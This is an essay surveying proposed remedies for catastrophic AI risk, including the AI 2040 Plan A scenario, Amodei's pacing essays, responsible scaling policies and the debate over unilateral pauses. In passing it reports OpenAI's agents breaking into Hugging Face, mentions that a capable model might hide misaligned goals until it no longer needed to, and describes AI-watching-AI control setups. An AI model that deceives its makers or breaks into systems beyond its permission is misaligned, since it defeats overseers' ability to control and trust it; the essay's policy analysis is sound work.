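Under the prohibition, general AI would stay roughly as capable as it is now. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, it keeps improving, but slowly and in several countries together. The group forecasts AI development, and its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* instead describes what the group would like to happen. Under this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not expect governments to follow it.

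Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the authors, explained the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise:

- **Time.** Governments prevent an intelligence explosion, so that research advances every year at something like a normal pace.
- **Transparency.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations stay private.
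- **Diffusion.** Other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group has the only powerful AI.
- **Reversibility.** The world's stock of chips would keep growing during the deal, so if it collapsed, a new race might run on ten or a hundred times more compute. The two sides would therefore arrange to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it broke down.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, describes how the two countries would check on each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both could inspect. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The monitoring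 equipment still needs one or two years of development. Kokotajlo puts its initial cost at less than $10 billion.

The two countries would set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI that matches the best human experts, keep it under heavy guard and set it to work on alignment. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The hope is still to finish within a decade or two, partly because arms agreements tend to collapse. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the last treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026.

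Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036–37. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year. Larsen and his co-authors put the chance of governments adopting anything like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo would still see a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

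The scenario includes four of those alternatives, which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises in a line each:

- **Plan S** shuts down the development of superintelligence altogether, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes.
- **Plan B** fights China, for instance by sabotaging rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C** uses up the leader's advantage over its rivals to make its own AI safer.
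- **Plan D** races to superintelligence, which is roughly what the world is doing now.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the clearest account of the group's order of preference. Eli Lifland, who also worked on the scenario, writes that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The pause would be temporary, while the countries negotiated either Plan A or Plan S. The group would turn to Plan B only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

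The group sympathises with Plan S but doubts that a shutdown would win enough support or stay stable. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects that humans working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. The two camps would therefore take much the same first steps, despite disagreeing about the final goal.

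### Pacing by law and company agreement

Dario Amodei opposes a pause but now wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares a pause then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI progress accelerated as AI increasingly helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

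Pacing does not mean that companies stop training models. They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, not necessarily in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
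2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

At the end of November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation for the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most novel element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that developed a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

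The wait targets the feedback loop directly, but Lifland expects only a modest delay. The AI Futures Project modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, generously assuming that it applied to every small improvement in a model. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and about 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The ranges were very wide, so the real effect could be quite different.

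Others in the group would cap compute instead. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the reports. In their illustration, a company cuts the share it spends on making models more capable from 64% to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

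The AI Futures Project has also shifted its position on whether an international deal or serious American regulation should come first. Its scenario puts the deal first, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting at home may be better, partly because it would slow China as well. Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods, and those models and methods would be less advanced if American companies went slower.

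Amodei says little about when pacing would end, and a waiting period would start again with each new model. He admits some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland suspects that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to be nearly enough. Lifland himself thinks many years of slowdown will be needed, far more than the American lead over China allows.

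In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies took sides on pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that the benefits would be well worth the considerable cost. Days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI had published its own call for mandatory national safety requirements. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international ways of deciding when development should slow "or stop".

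Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's September call. Musk's support is a little surprising, because he has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reported that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

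### Conditional commitments by companies

A company can also promise to pause under certain conditions. In September 2023 the evaluation group that became METR proposed "responsible scaling policies," and Anthropic adopted the first one that month. Under such a policy, a company names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each would require. It then tests its models. If a model acquires one of these abilities before the safeguards are ready, the company unilaterally pauses the model's training or release until they are.

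Anthropic arranged its requirements in AI Safety Levels, which it modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The approach appealed to people who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive, because it required a company to stop only if it built a dangerous model.

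In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which no longer obliged it to halt on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its leaders argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the world might end up less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also strengthens Anthropic's commitment to reporting, with regular public reports on risk.

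This autumn the company also added an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping up a wait of this length for as long as AI was speeding up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely. This condition is broad, but Anthropic alone would judge whether it had been met.

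The problem with all these policies is that the company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the rules. Evaluators working inside the company would make broken promises easier to notice, but they could not force the company to keep its promises.

### Disclosure, testing and audit rules

Legislators could turn such promises into duties. Three of the five principles in Amodei's November essay would do this. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents it caused. Government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations would test the models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and worked as described.

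This access goes well beyond an ordinary audit, since the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could look at how a company trains its models as well as at the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI has also committed to admitting them. Lehane's list of federal rules overlaps with Amodei's and includes common testing requirements, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

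Under these rules alone, a company could report a danger, pass its audit and carry on, so Amodei would also let officials block a model. Lifland supports this power and all three requirements, but he thinks officials could hardly avoid disputed judgements about which models to block, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. The requirements would have no end date, like safety rules in most industries. He also argues that a company that follows the rules should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

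The obvious worry is that political institutions move too slowly to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June 2026, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI was by then writing most of the code at the major AI companies, though about four years earlier models could barely produce a coherent line.

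### Alignment research first

Some advocates would concentrate on making AI safe rather than on slowing its development. This approach requires no pause or legislation, but companies must give safety researchers enough staff and computing power. Besides alignment, researchers work on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may have the wrong goals. The guarded data centres in Plan A are an elaborate example, in which AIs from other companies watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people.

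The most ambitious version is to automate the research. Developers would build AI about as good as a human expert, make sure it was aligned or under control, and have it work out how to align smarter AI. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team for this in 2023, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and disbanded it within a year. Automated research is also a central aim of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

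*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how long researchers would have at different levels of political support. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and later helped write *AI 2040*, which uses similar letters. With strong international cooperation, researchers might have ten years. If only the US government helped, they might have one to three years, and if they depended on a leading company's advantage over its rivals, two to nine months. With the least support, a small team inside an unsympathetic company would do what it could with a little computing power, and a researcher might work hard on that plan without thinking it a good one.

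Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve the problem, partly because a capable model might deliberately hide that it had the wrong goals until it no longer needed to. If human-level AIs were honestly helping, he thinks, a billion of them working at 100 times human speed might solve it in a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first such AIs would be either aligned or controllable.

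Researchers also have no agreed test for whether alignment has been solved. An inspector can check whether training exceeds a ban's numerical limit, but researchers who say they have solved alignment would have to persuade other researchers.

### Keeping careful developers or democracies ahead

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, believed they could make AI safer by building it themselves. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practice is compatible with commercial success, and competition then pushes other companies to copy it. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

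Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic encourages both a race to the top and a race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is far too low to make this worthwhile.

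Others apply the same reasoning to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the fullest case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI that could do the work of a human researcher by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and predicted that the US government would end up running a national project. He thought a lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment, while a lead of a month or two would force it to race. He accepted that nobody had solved alignment for superintelligence, but believed it was solvable.

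The practical measures are mostly about chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei argued that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to help it during the critical period. He also wanted laws to protect civil liberties, because democracies could abuse powerful AI too. In November he supported three American export-control bills. Customs officers and chip makers can check whether some of these measures are followed, but outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether the leader in AI was being careful.

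In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow its AI research without falling behind China. Parrack holds that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, that computing power can increasingly serve as a supply of researchers and workers. The argument could fail if, for example, China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if the export controls did not hold.

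### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that some technologies should develop faster. He set out this idea, which he calls d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The d stands chiefly for "defensive", and also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He asks which inventions make it easier to protect people than to attack them, rather than how fast technology as a whole should go. His examples include better ventilation and vaccines against pandemics, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help people judge what is true. Researchers, investors and public funders would build these things without needing permission or inspection.

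The accelerationists described earlier deny the danger, but Buterin estimated the chance that AI would destroy humanity at around 10%. He has conceded that defences may not be ready in time if superintelligence is only a few years away. In a follow-up in January 2025, he proposed holding companies and users liable for harm and keeping a temporary global pause in reserve. Large AI chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two.

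Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up with attack, since some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a period in which AI can attack computer systems faster than anyone can secure them.

### Which remedies fit together

Disclosure and testing rules are compatible with almost all the other remedies. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both support such rules, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start its staged plan with transparency measures. Defensive technology is also compatible with most of the other remedies. In *AI 2040*, countries spend a little of their new wealth on it.

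The prohibition and Plan A need much the same groundwork, since both require governments to find the world's chips and inspect data centres. Pacing could come before either, as Larsen and Dean intend. But governments would eventually have to choose between them. The prohibition keeps general AI below a fixed limit until alignment is solved, while Plan A would use AI as good as the best human experts to solve it. Supporters of the prohibition can support most alignment research but must reject any that requires more capable models.

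Staying ahead, which means keeping one company or group of countries in front, is the hardest remedy to combine with the others. It conflicts with Plan A, under which companies would publish their research and rivals would catch up, and with the prohibition, under which the United States would give up its lead. Amodei can combine it with pacing because pacing would slow the leaders without removing their lead. Company commitments are compatible with any remedy that allows frontier training to continue, but would be mostly redundant if governments banned it.

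| Remedy | Who acts | How it works | Main assumption | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International prohibition | Governments, with the US and China leading | Ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, limits on research, inspection of chips | World leaders will come to fear superintelligence enough to stop | A hidden project trains a model far above the limit |
| Slowdown by agreement with China | The US and China, then other countries | Shared ceiling on capability, open research, joint inspection | AI as good as the best experts can safely help to solve alignment | One side raises its ceiling alone, or expert-level AIs escape their guards |
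| Pacing by law and company agreement | Frontier developers and democratic governments first | Waiting periods, limits on the rate of progress, power to block models | A modest delay is enough, and the leaders can afford it | Companies use the extra time, and the next models still outrun their safeguards |
| Conditional company commitments | Each developer | Promise to hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | Companies will keep a promise when it becomes expensive | A company reaches its own threshold and relaxes the rule |
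| Disclosure, testing and audit | Legislators, regulators and outside evaluators | Risk assessments, incident reports, mandatory tests | Tests reveal a danger in time for someone to act | A model passes its tests and then causes a disaster |
| Alignment research first | Researchers and the companies that fund them | Methods for aligning models, or for using them safely if they are misaligned | Researchers can solve the problem before superintelligence arrives | More capable models still deceive their makers despite the best methods |
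| Keeping careful developers or democracies ahead | Careful companies and democratic governments | Commercial leadership, export controls, protection of secrets | The leader will use its lead for safety | The danger becomes clear and the leader does not slow down |
| Defensive acceleration | Inventors, investors and public funders | Faster work on protective technology | Defence can keep pace with attack | A catastrophic attack succeeds because no affordable defence exists |

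## Why people who see the same danger choose different remedies

Benford and Snow expected a diagnosis to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable. A small calculation suggests how wide the choice can remain. Ruth and Omar are imaginary advocates, and their numbers are illustrative and come from no survey or published forecast. They agree on three things:

- If nobody attempts a pause, the risk of a catastrophe is 30%.
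- Under a successful global pause, the risk is 5%.
- An attempt to get a global pause has a 25% chance of success.

They disagree only about what follows a failed attempt. Ruth thinks it would leave the risk at 35%, because careful companies would lose a little time and goodwill. Omar thinks it would raise the risk to 50%, because careful companies would have stopped while careless ones carried on. Each of them can now work out the total risk of trying:

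- **Ruth:** (0.25 × 5%) + (0.75 × 35%) = 27.5%. This is below 30%, so she campaigns for the pause.
- **Omar:** (0.25 × 5%) + (0.75 × 50%) = 38.75%. This is above 30%, so he opposes the campaign.

The same sum gives the break-even chance of success, at which trying and not trying are equally risky. If p is the chance of success and F is the risk after a failure, then 5p + F(1 − p) = 30, so p = (F − 30) / (F − 5). This is 5/30, or about 17%, for Ruth and 20/45, or about 44%, for Omar. If the chance of success is between those two figures, Ruth would advise a government to try and Omar would advise it not to, even though they describe the danger in the same words.

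If the chance of success stays at 25%, trying becomes a mistake when failure would raise the risk above about 38%. Ruth and Omar therefore disagree about whether a failed attempt would add more than eight points to the risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

This calculation is crude. It leaves out partial pauses, and campaigns that fail but make governments more careful. It also treats "trying" as one act, although writing to a legislator is a much smaller step than closing a company's research division. And it assumes that people should choose whichever course has the lowest risk, an assumption some of the advocates below reject.

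### The pause debate of 2023

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, hosted a debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog the next month that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant, whether one was possible and whether it would help.

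People used the word "pause" for several different proposals. One was a halt of a fixed number of months, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's letter of spring 2023. Another would have the leading companies wait to pause until AI was about to become dangerous. Others wanted a halt until regulators were ready to approve new models, or an open-ended global stop. Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, argued for taking the issue to the public.

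Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably backfire. She thought alignment research was going fairly well and depended on access to capable models. A pause might also push research into less careful hands, and leave a stock of unused computing power that would let progress jump once the pause ended. Ruth and Omar would not share this objection, because they agree that a successful pause would make the world much safer, which Belrose doubted.

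In *Richard Ngo's shortform*, Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, was more concerned with how the argument would affect the people having it. He described two ways the AI safety community might develop, and admitted that he had caricatured both. He thought the movement's focus on technical alignment had been a good influence on its direction. Estimates of risk don't capture this worry, because a campaign could succeed and still leave the community worse at research.

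### The case against stopping alone

The pause that leading companies save until the last moment is the core of a fallback plan that Alexander (2026) defended in *Against SURA*. He published it on 31 October on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the AI risk community argues. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and it is Alexander's name for a view that makes three demands:

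- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the others to race on.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment, and even if their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if a rival such as China continues.

He adds that people who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

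Alexander borrows the plan labels from *AI 2040* but makes them much broader. His Plan A is any global pause, ideally one lasting decades. His Plan C is for a world that fails to get one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasted. They would spend that time on alignment, with the help of AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Just before the careless company could release its own superintelligence, they would release one that they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause does not come in time.

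The two plans need different preparations. Plan A needs a worried public, informed politicians and technology to check that everyone keeps to a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, with excellent alignment teams and leaders who will actually use up that lead when the time comes.

Alexander writes that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, they put more effort into Plan A. He thinks this change was right but has now gone too far. Newer members do not know that anyone took Plan C seriously, and some people would sacrifice it for a tiny improvement, or none, in the odds of Plan A. Alexander is therefore closer to Omar than to Ruth, but he still wants people to campaign for a global pause. He objects to campaigns that work by taking the careful companies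 out of the race.

### Whether stopping alone would ruin the fallback

Anthropic used much the same premise when it dropped its promise to halt on its own. In June, the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the company had repeated the warning and asked developers to set up a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.

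The economics blogger Nicholas Decker came out in support of Alexander two days after his post. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that safety measures such as heavier monitoring during training, or delays when something looks risky, cost money and time. He thinks a company can adopt them only if it has a lead over its rivals and some market power. If the leading companies stopped now, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would then take more risks.

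Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that Plan A probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance lies in carrying out Plan C well, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that the two plans compete as much as Alexander believes, because public alarm, informed politicians and better alignment teams would help with both. He thinks it would hurt Plan C if everybody followed SURA to the letter, but he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. If he is right, a failed attempt to get a pause would not increase the risk, and any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

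Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea and admitted as much deep in his own post. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a better one:

1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities as well.
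2. It defines the pause in its own terms, to fit its existing teams. This is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and the company can adapt the definition later as others join.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of firing them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

The last step limits how much a company loses if its pause fails. A company that stopped for three months and then resumed would have lost at most about three months of its lead, and its staff would have spent part of that time on alignment. Omar, by contrast, pictures careful companies leaving the field for good. But a competitor who expects the pause to lapse has a reason to wait it out, so the condition that limits the loss may also make the pause less persuasive.

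Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if others do. Irving thinks Alexander has the game theory wrong, because persuading a company to make that promise is not necessarily easier than persuading it to stop. To keep the promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing and why, which companies seldom do. Irving's own plan, in which a company stops first, requires a similar judgement about whether others have followed. But by then its rivals will have had some time to respond, so the evidence should be better.

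### Whether the fallback would work

People who think Plan C would fail find stopping alone much more attractive, since they have nothing to lose by wrecking it. Mowshowitz lists that belief among four that, on Alexander's account, lead people to SURA. The other three are that racing is wrong in itself, that it uses up valuable time, and that resignations help raise awareness and win a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA might still be a good idea if all four were false, because other arguments could support it.

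Mowshowitz says he is unsure whether Plan C would fail. He respects the people who think alignment is almost hopeless under such conditions, but they have not fully convinced him. He thinks alignment might be difficult but very doable, and that building superintelligence might be disastrous even if researchers had solved alignment.

In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander put the crux more precisely. Rather than ask simply whether alignment was easy or hard, he preferred to ask how hard it would be for 10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for what would feel to them like a century. He was assuming a slow takeoff, in which leaps the size of a GPT generation would come months apart for about a year before they started coming days apart. He also thought it almost trivially true that companies were open to persuasion, because they already had alignment teams and presumably held budget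 meetings about them.

If takeoff is much faster, the joint lead allows very little research. Greenblatt estimated two to nine months for a company that relies on its own lead. Soares expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers however much time they have.

Plan C also depends on someone stopping at the right moment. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but Amodei does not describe its strategy this way. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic could still use up its lead on alignment when the time came, but it has not adopted the plan Alexander is defending.

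### Whether employees should quit

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is the best evidence that quitting can raise awareness. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that it spread discussion of extinction further than even seasoned commentators would have predicted. He adds that many people had warned about AI for years, but their warnings had mostly died out within their own community. He credits the difference to the events of 2026, including OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works, but one success after a series of failures suggests only that it works when the news has already made people nervous.

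Alignment researchers face a harder choice about working at AI companies than people who make models more capable. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarizes both sides. Critics of alignment work at the companies believe that current techniques will not scale to superintelligence. They argue that the work may only speed a company up, since it must align a model somewhat before selling it, and may also prevent a small, frightening accident that would have persuaded humanity to pause. Defenders reply that researchers are learning things that might help with superintelligence. At the least, they say, the work should let people safely use AI that is one or two generations more advanced than they otherwise could, and that AI could help with alignment.

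Yair Halberstadt thinks this is a good debate but irrelevant to whether someone should take the job. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if one person refuses, the job will go to someone just as good who does not care about extinction. He advises people to take the job, announce in advance what would make them resign, and let their friends hold them to it. In a footnote he concedes that the same argument might also justify working on frontier capabilities, and that he has no clean answer.

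A commenter, RationalElf, found the argument self-defeating because if an equally good replacement is always available, people who care about extinction can safely go where nobody else would do the work, such as METR. RationalElf also doubted the premise, because alignment jobs at the top companies sometimes go unfilled or go to clearly weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that a replacement would work on whatever helped ship the next model.

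The companies probably know from their hiring whether replacements are as good as the people they replace. Coxon's resignation carried weight because he had taken the job, which is awkward for both sides.

### Whether it is wrong to take part

Some critics object to Plan C whatever its odds. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong regardless of their results), but he still thinks building something that might kill everyone looks wrong in this way. He writes that anyone who goes on building it needs an extremely good reason.

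Vitalik Buterin wrote the longest moral reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which compares Plan C with an American technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the AI race. Buterin finds Alexander's tone much more thoughtful, but thinks the two plans are functionally almost the same, because both are based on the idea that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so the good guys must build it first.

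Buterin's argument rests on a distinction from one of Alexander's own essays between "asymmetric weapons" such as reasoned debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Racing to build powerful AI looks symmetric, since a company that wrongly believed itself to be the responsible one could also follow Plan C. Buterin suspects that both sides in most human conflicts have good reasons to think they are right, so a rule that the righteous should win at any cost will often lead to ruin. He has only medium confidence in all this.

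The comparison is a little unfair to Plan C, since the whole purpose of Alexander's plan is the pause at the end, and an open race has no such pause. But the pause will happen only if the companies keep to it, and until then outsiders couldn't tell Plan C from an open race.

Alexander answered on X, and Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, reprints part of the answer. Alexander says he favours bargains in which everybody wins. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree one. What he rejects is the idea that, once the bargaining has failed, people should press the better side to surrender. He offers four comparisons:

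- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not ask their candidates to drop out midway through a race.
- He would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or its soldiers to desert, because war is evil.
- He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but no country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but if honest people left, worse ones would dominate it.

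Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied on 3 December with comparisons of his own. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, and one of them is doing it only to keep the other from getting there first. In a third, an addictive social network is killing its users, and an equally deadly competitor promises to become safe once everyone has joined. In each case he asks whether to reward the second party or condemn it too.

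The comparisons differ in two ways that neither man spells out. In Alexander's, the better side's victory is at least tolerable, since nobody expects a Ukrainian victory to destroy Ukraine, while in Pace's the better side is building the same deadly thing as the worse one. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how likely a careful company's superintelligence is to kill everyone, which is a question about the danger itself. The Mexican and nuclear examples also include a government strong enough to disrupt one of the plotters, and so presumably the other. This makes condemning both sides a practical policy, whereas Alexander is describing what to do when no such authority has acted.

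### How many years, and whether China must join

The AI Futures Project and Amodei both expect serious danger soon, and their dispute looks at first like one about diplomacy. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues for an extra year or two on the grounds that researchers have an almost endless supply of things to learn from current models.

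Lifland replies that a year or two would not make the risk very small, because he does not think researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' vague plans to have AI speed up the safety work. He expects the work to take longer than the American lead over China will last, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei's September plan included trying to reach one, but Lifland notes that the November essay hardly mentions international coordination.

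Advocates disagree about China largely because they disagree about how long alignment will take. If it takes 18 months and the American lead is about as long, the United States can slow down alone and still be first. If it takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and the delay will end early unless China agrees to it. Parrack argues that American computing power matters more than a lead measured in months. If so, the United States could slow down alone for longer, but probably not for a decade.

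Amodei also thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He therefore rejects the immediate pause that Lifland would start with.

According to Lifland, the project's modelling shows that Anthropic's voluntary steps would gain little time. If the company kept up its 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, the automation of nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. Delaying the start of a large training run by six weeks while research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group suspects this is a slight underestimate. These steps would be a small start for someone who thinks a year's delay is needed and almost irrelevant to someone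 who wants ten.

Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei's optimism is connected to his position. He writes that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place or while tied for first. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down.

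### What the disagreements are about

**Hidden differences in how people judge the danger** explain much of the disagreement over remedies. People who "agree that AI is dangerous" may put the risk anywhere from 10% to over 90%, and this changes which remedy makes sense even if they agree about politics. The table uses the earlier illustrative calculation, which assumes that a successful pause leaves the risk at 5% and that a failed attempt always adds five percentage points.

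| Risk if nobody tries | Risk after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 17% |
| 90% | 95% | 6% |

If the risk is 90%, almost any attempt at a pause is worth making, and Soares can support one without a special theory of politics. If the risk is 10%, a pause can remove only five points of it, so the same small penalty for failure matters much more.

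Views on timing also affect which remedy people choose. Decker accepts that AI could kill everyone, for instance by evading the systems that monitor it and then using biological weapons, or by convincing governments that they were under nuclear attack. But he sees no realistic path to this for at least three years. He reaches the same conclusion as Alexander though he considers the danger less severe, so people can also choose the same remedy while disagreeing about the danger. Lifland and Amodei also differ, chiefly on how hard alignment is.

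**Forecasts about politics** divide people who agree on all of that. Mowshowitz's list of the most common objections to the AI Futures Project's Plan A begins with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it. In his history of the field, Alexander says most people moved from Plan C towards Plan A after 2023 because a pause looked more achievable. He doesn't claim that they had become more frightened.

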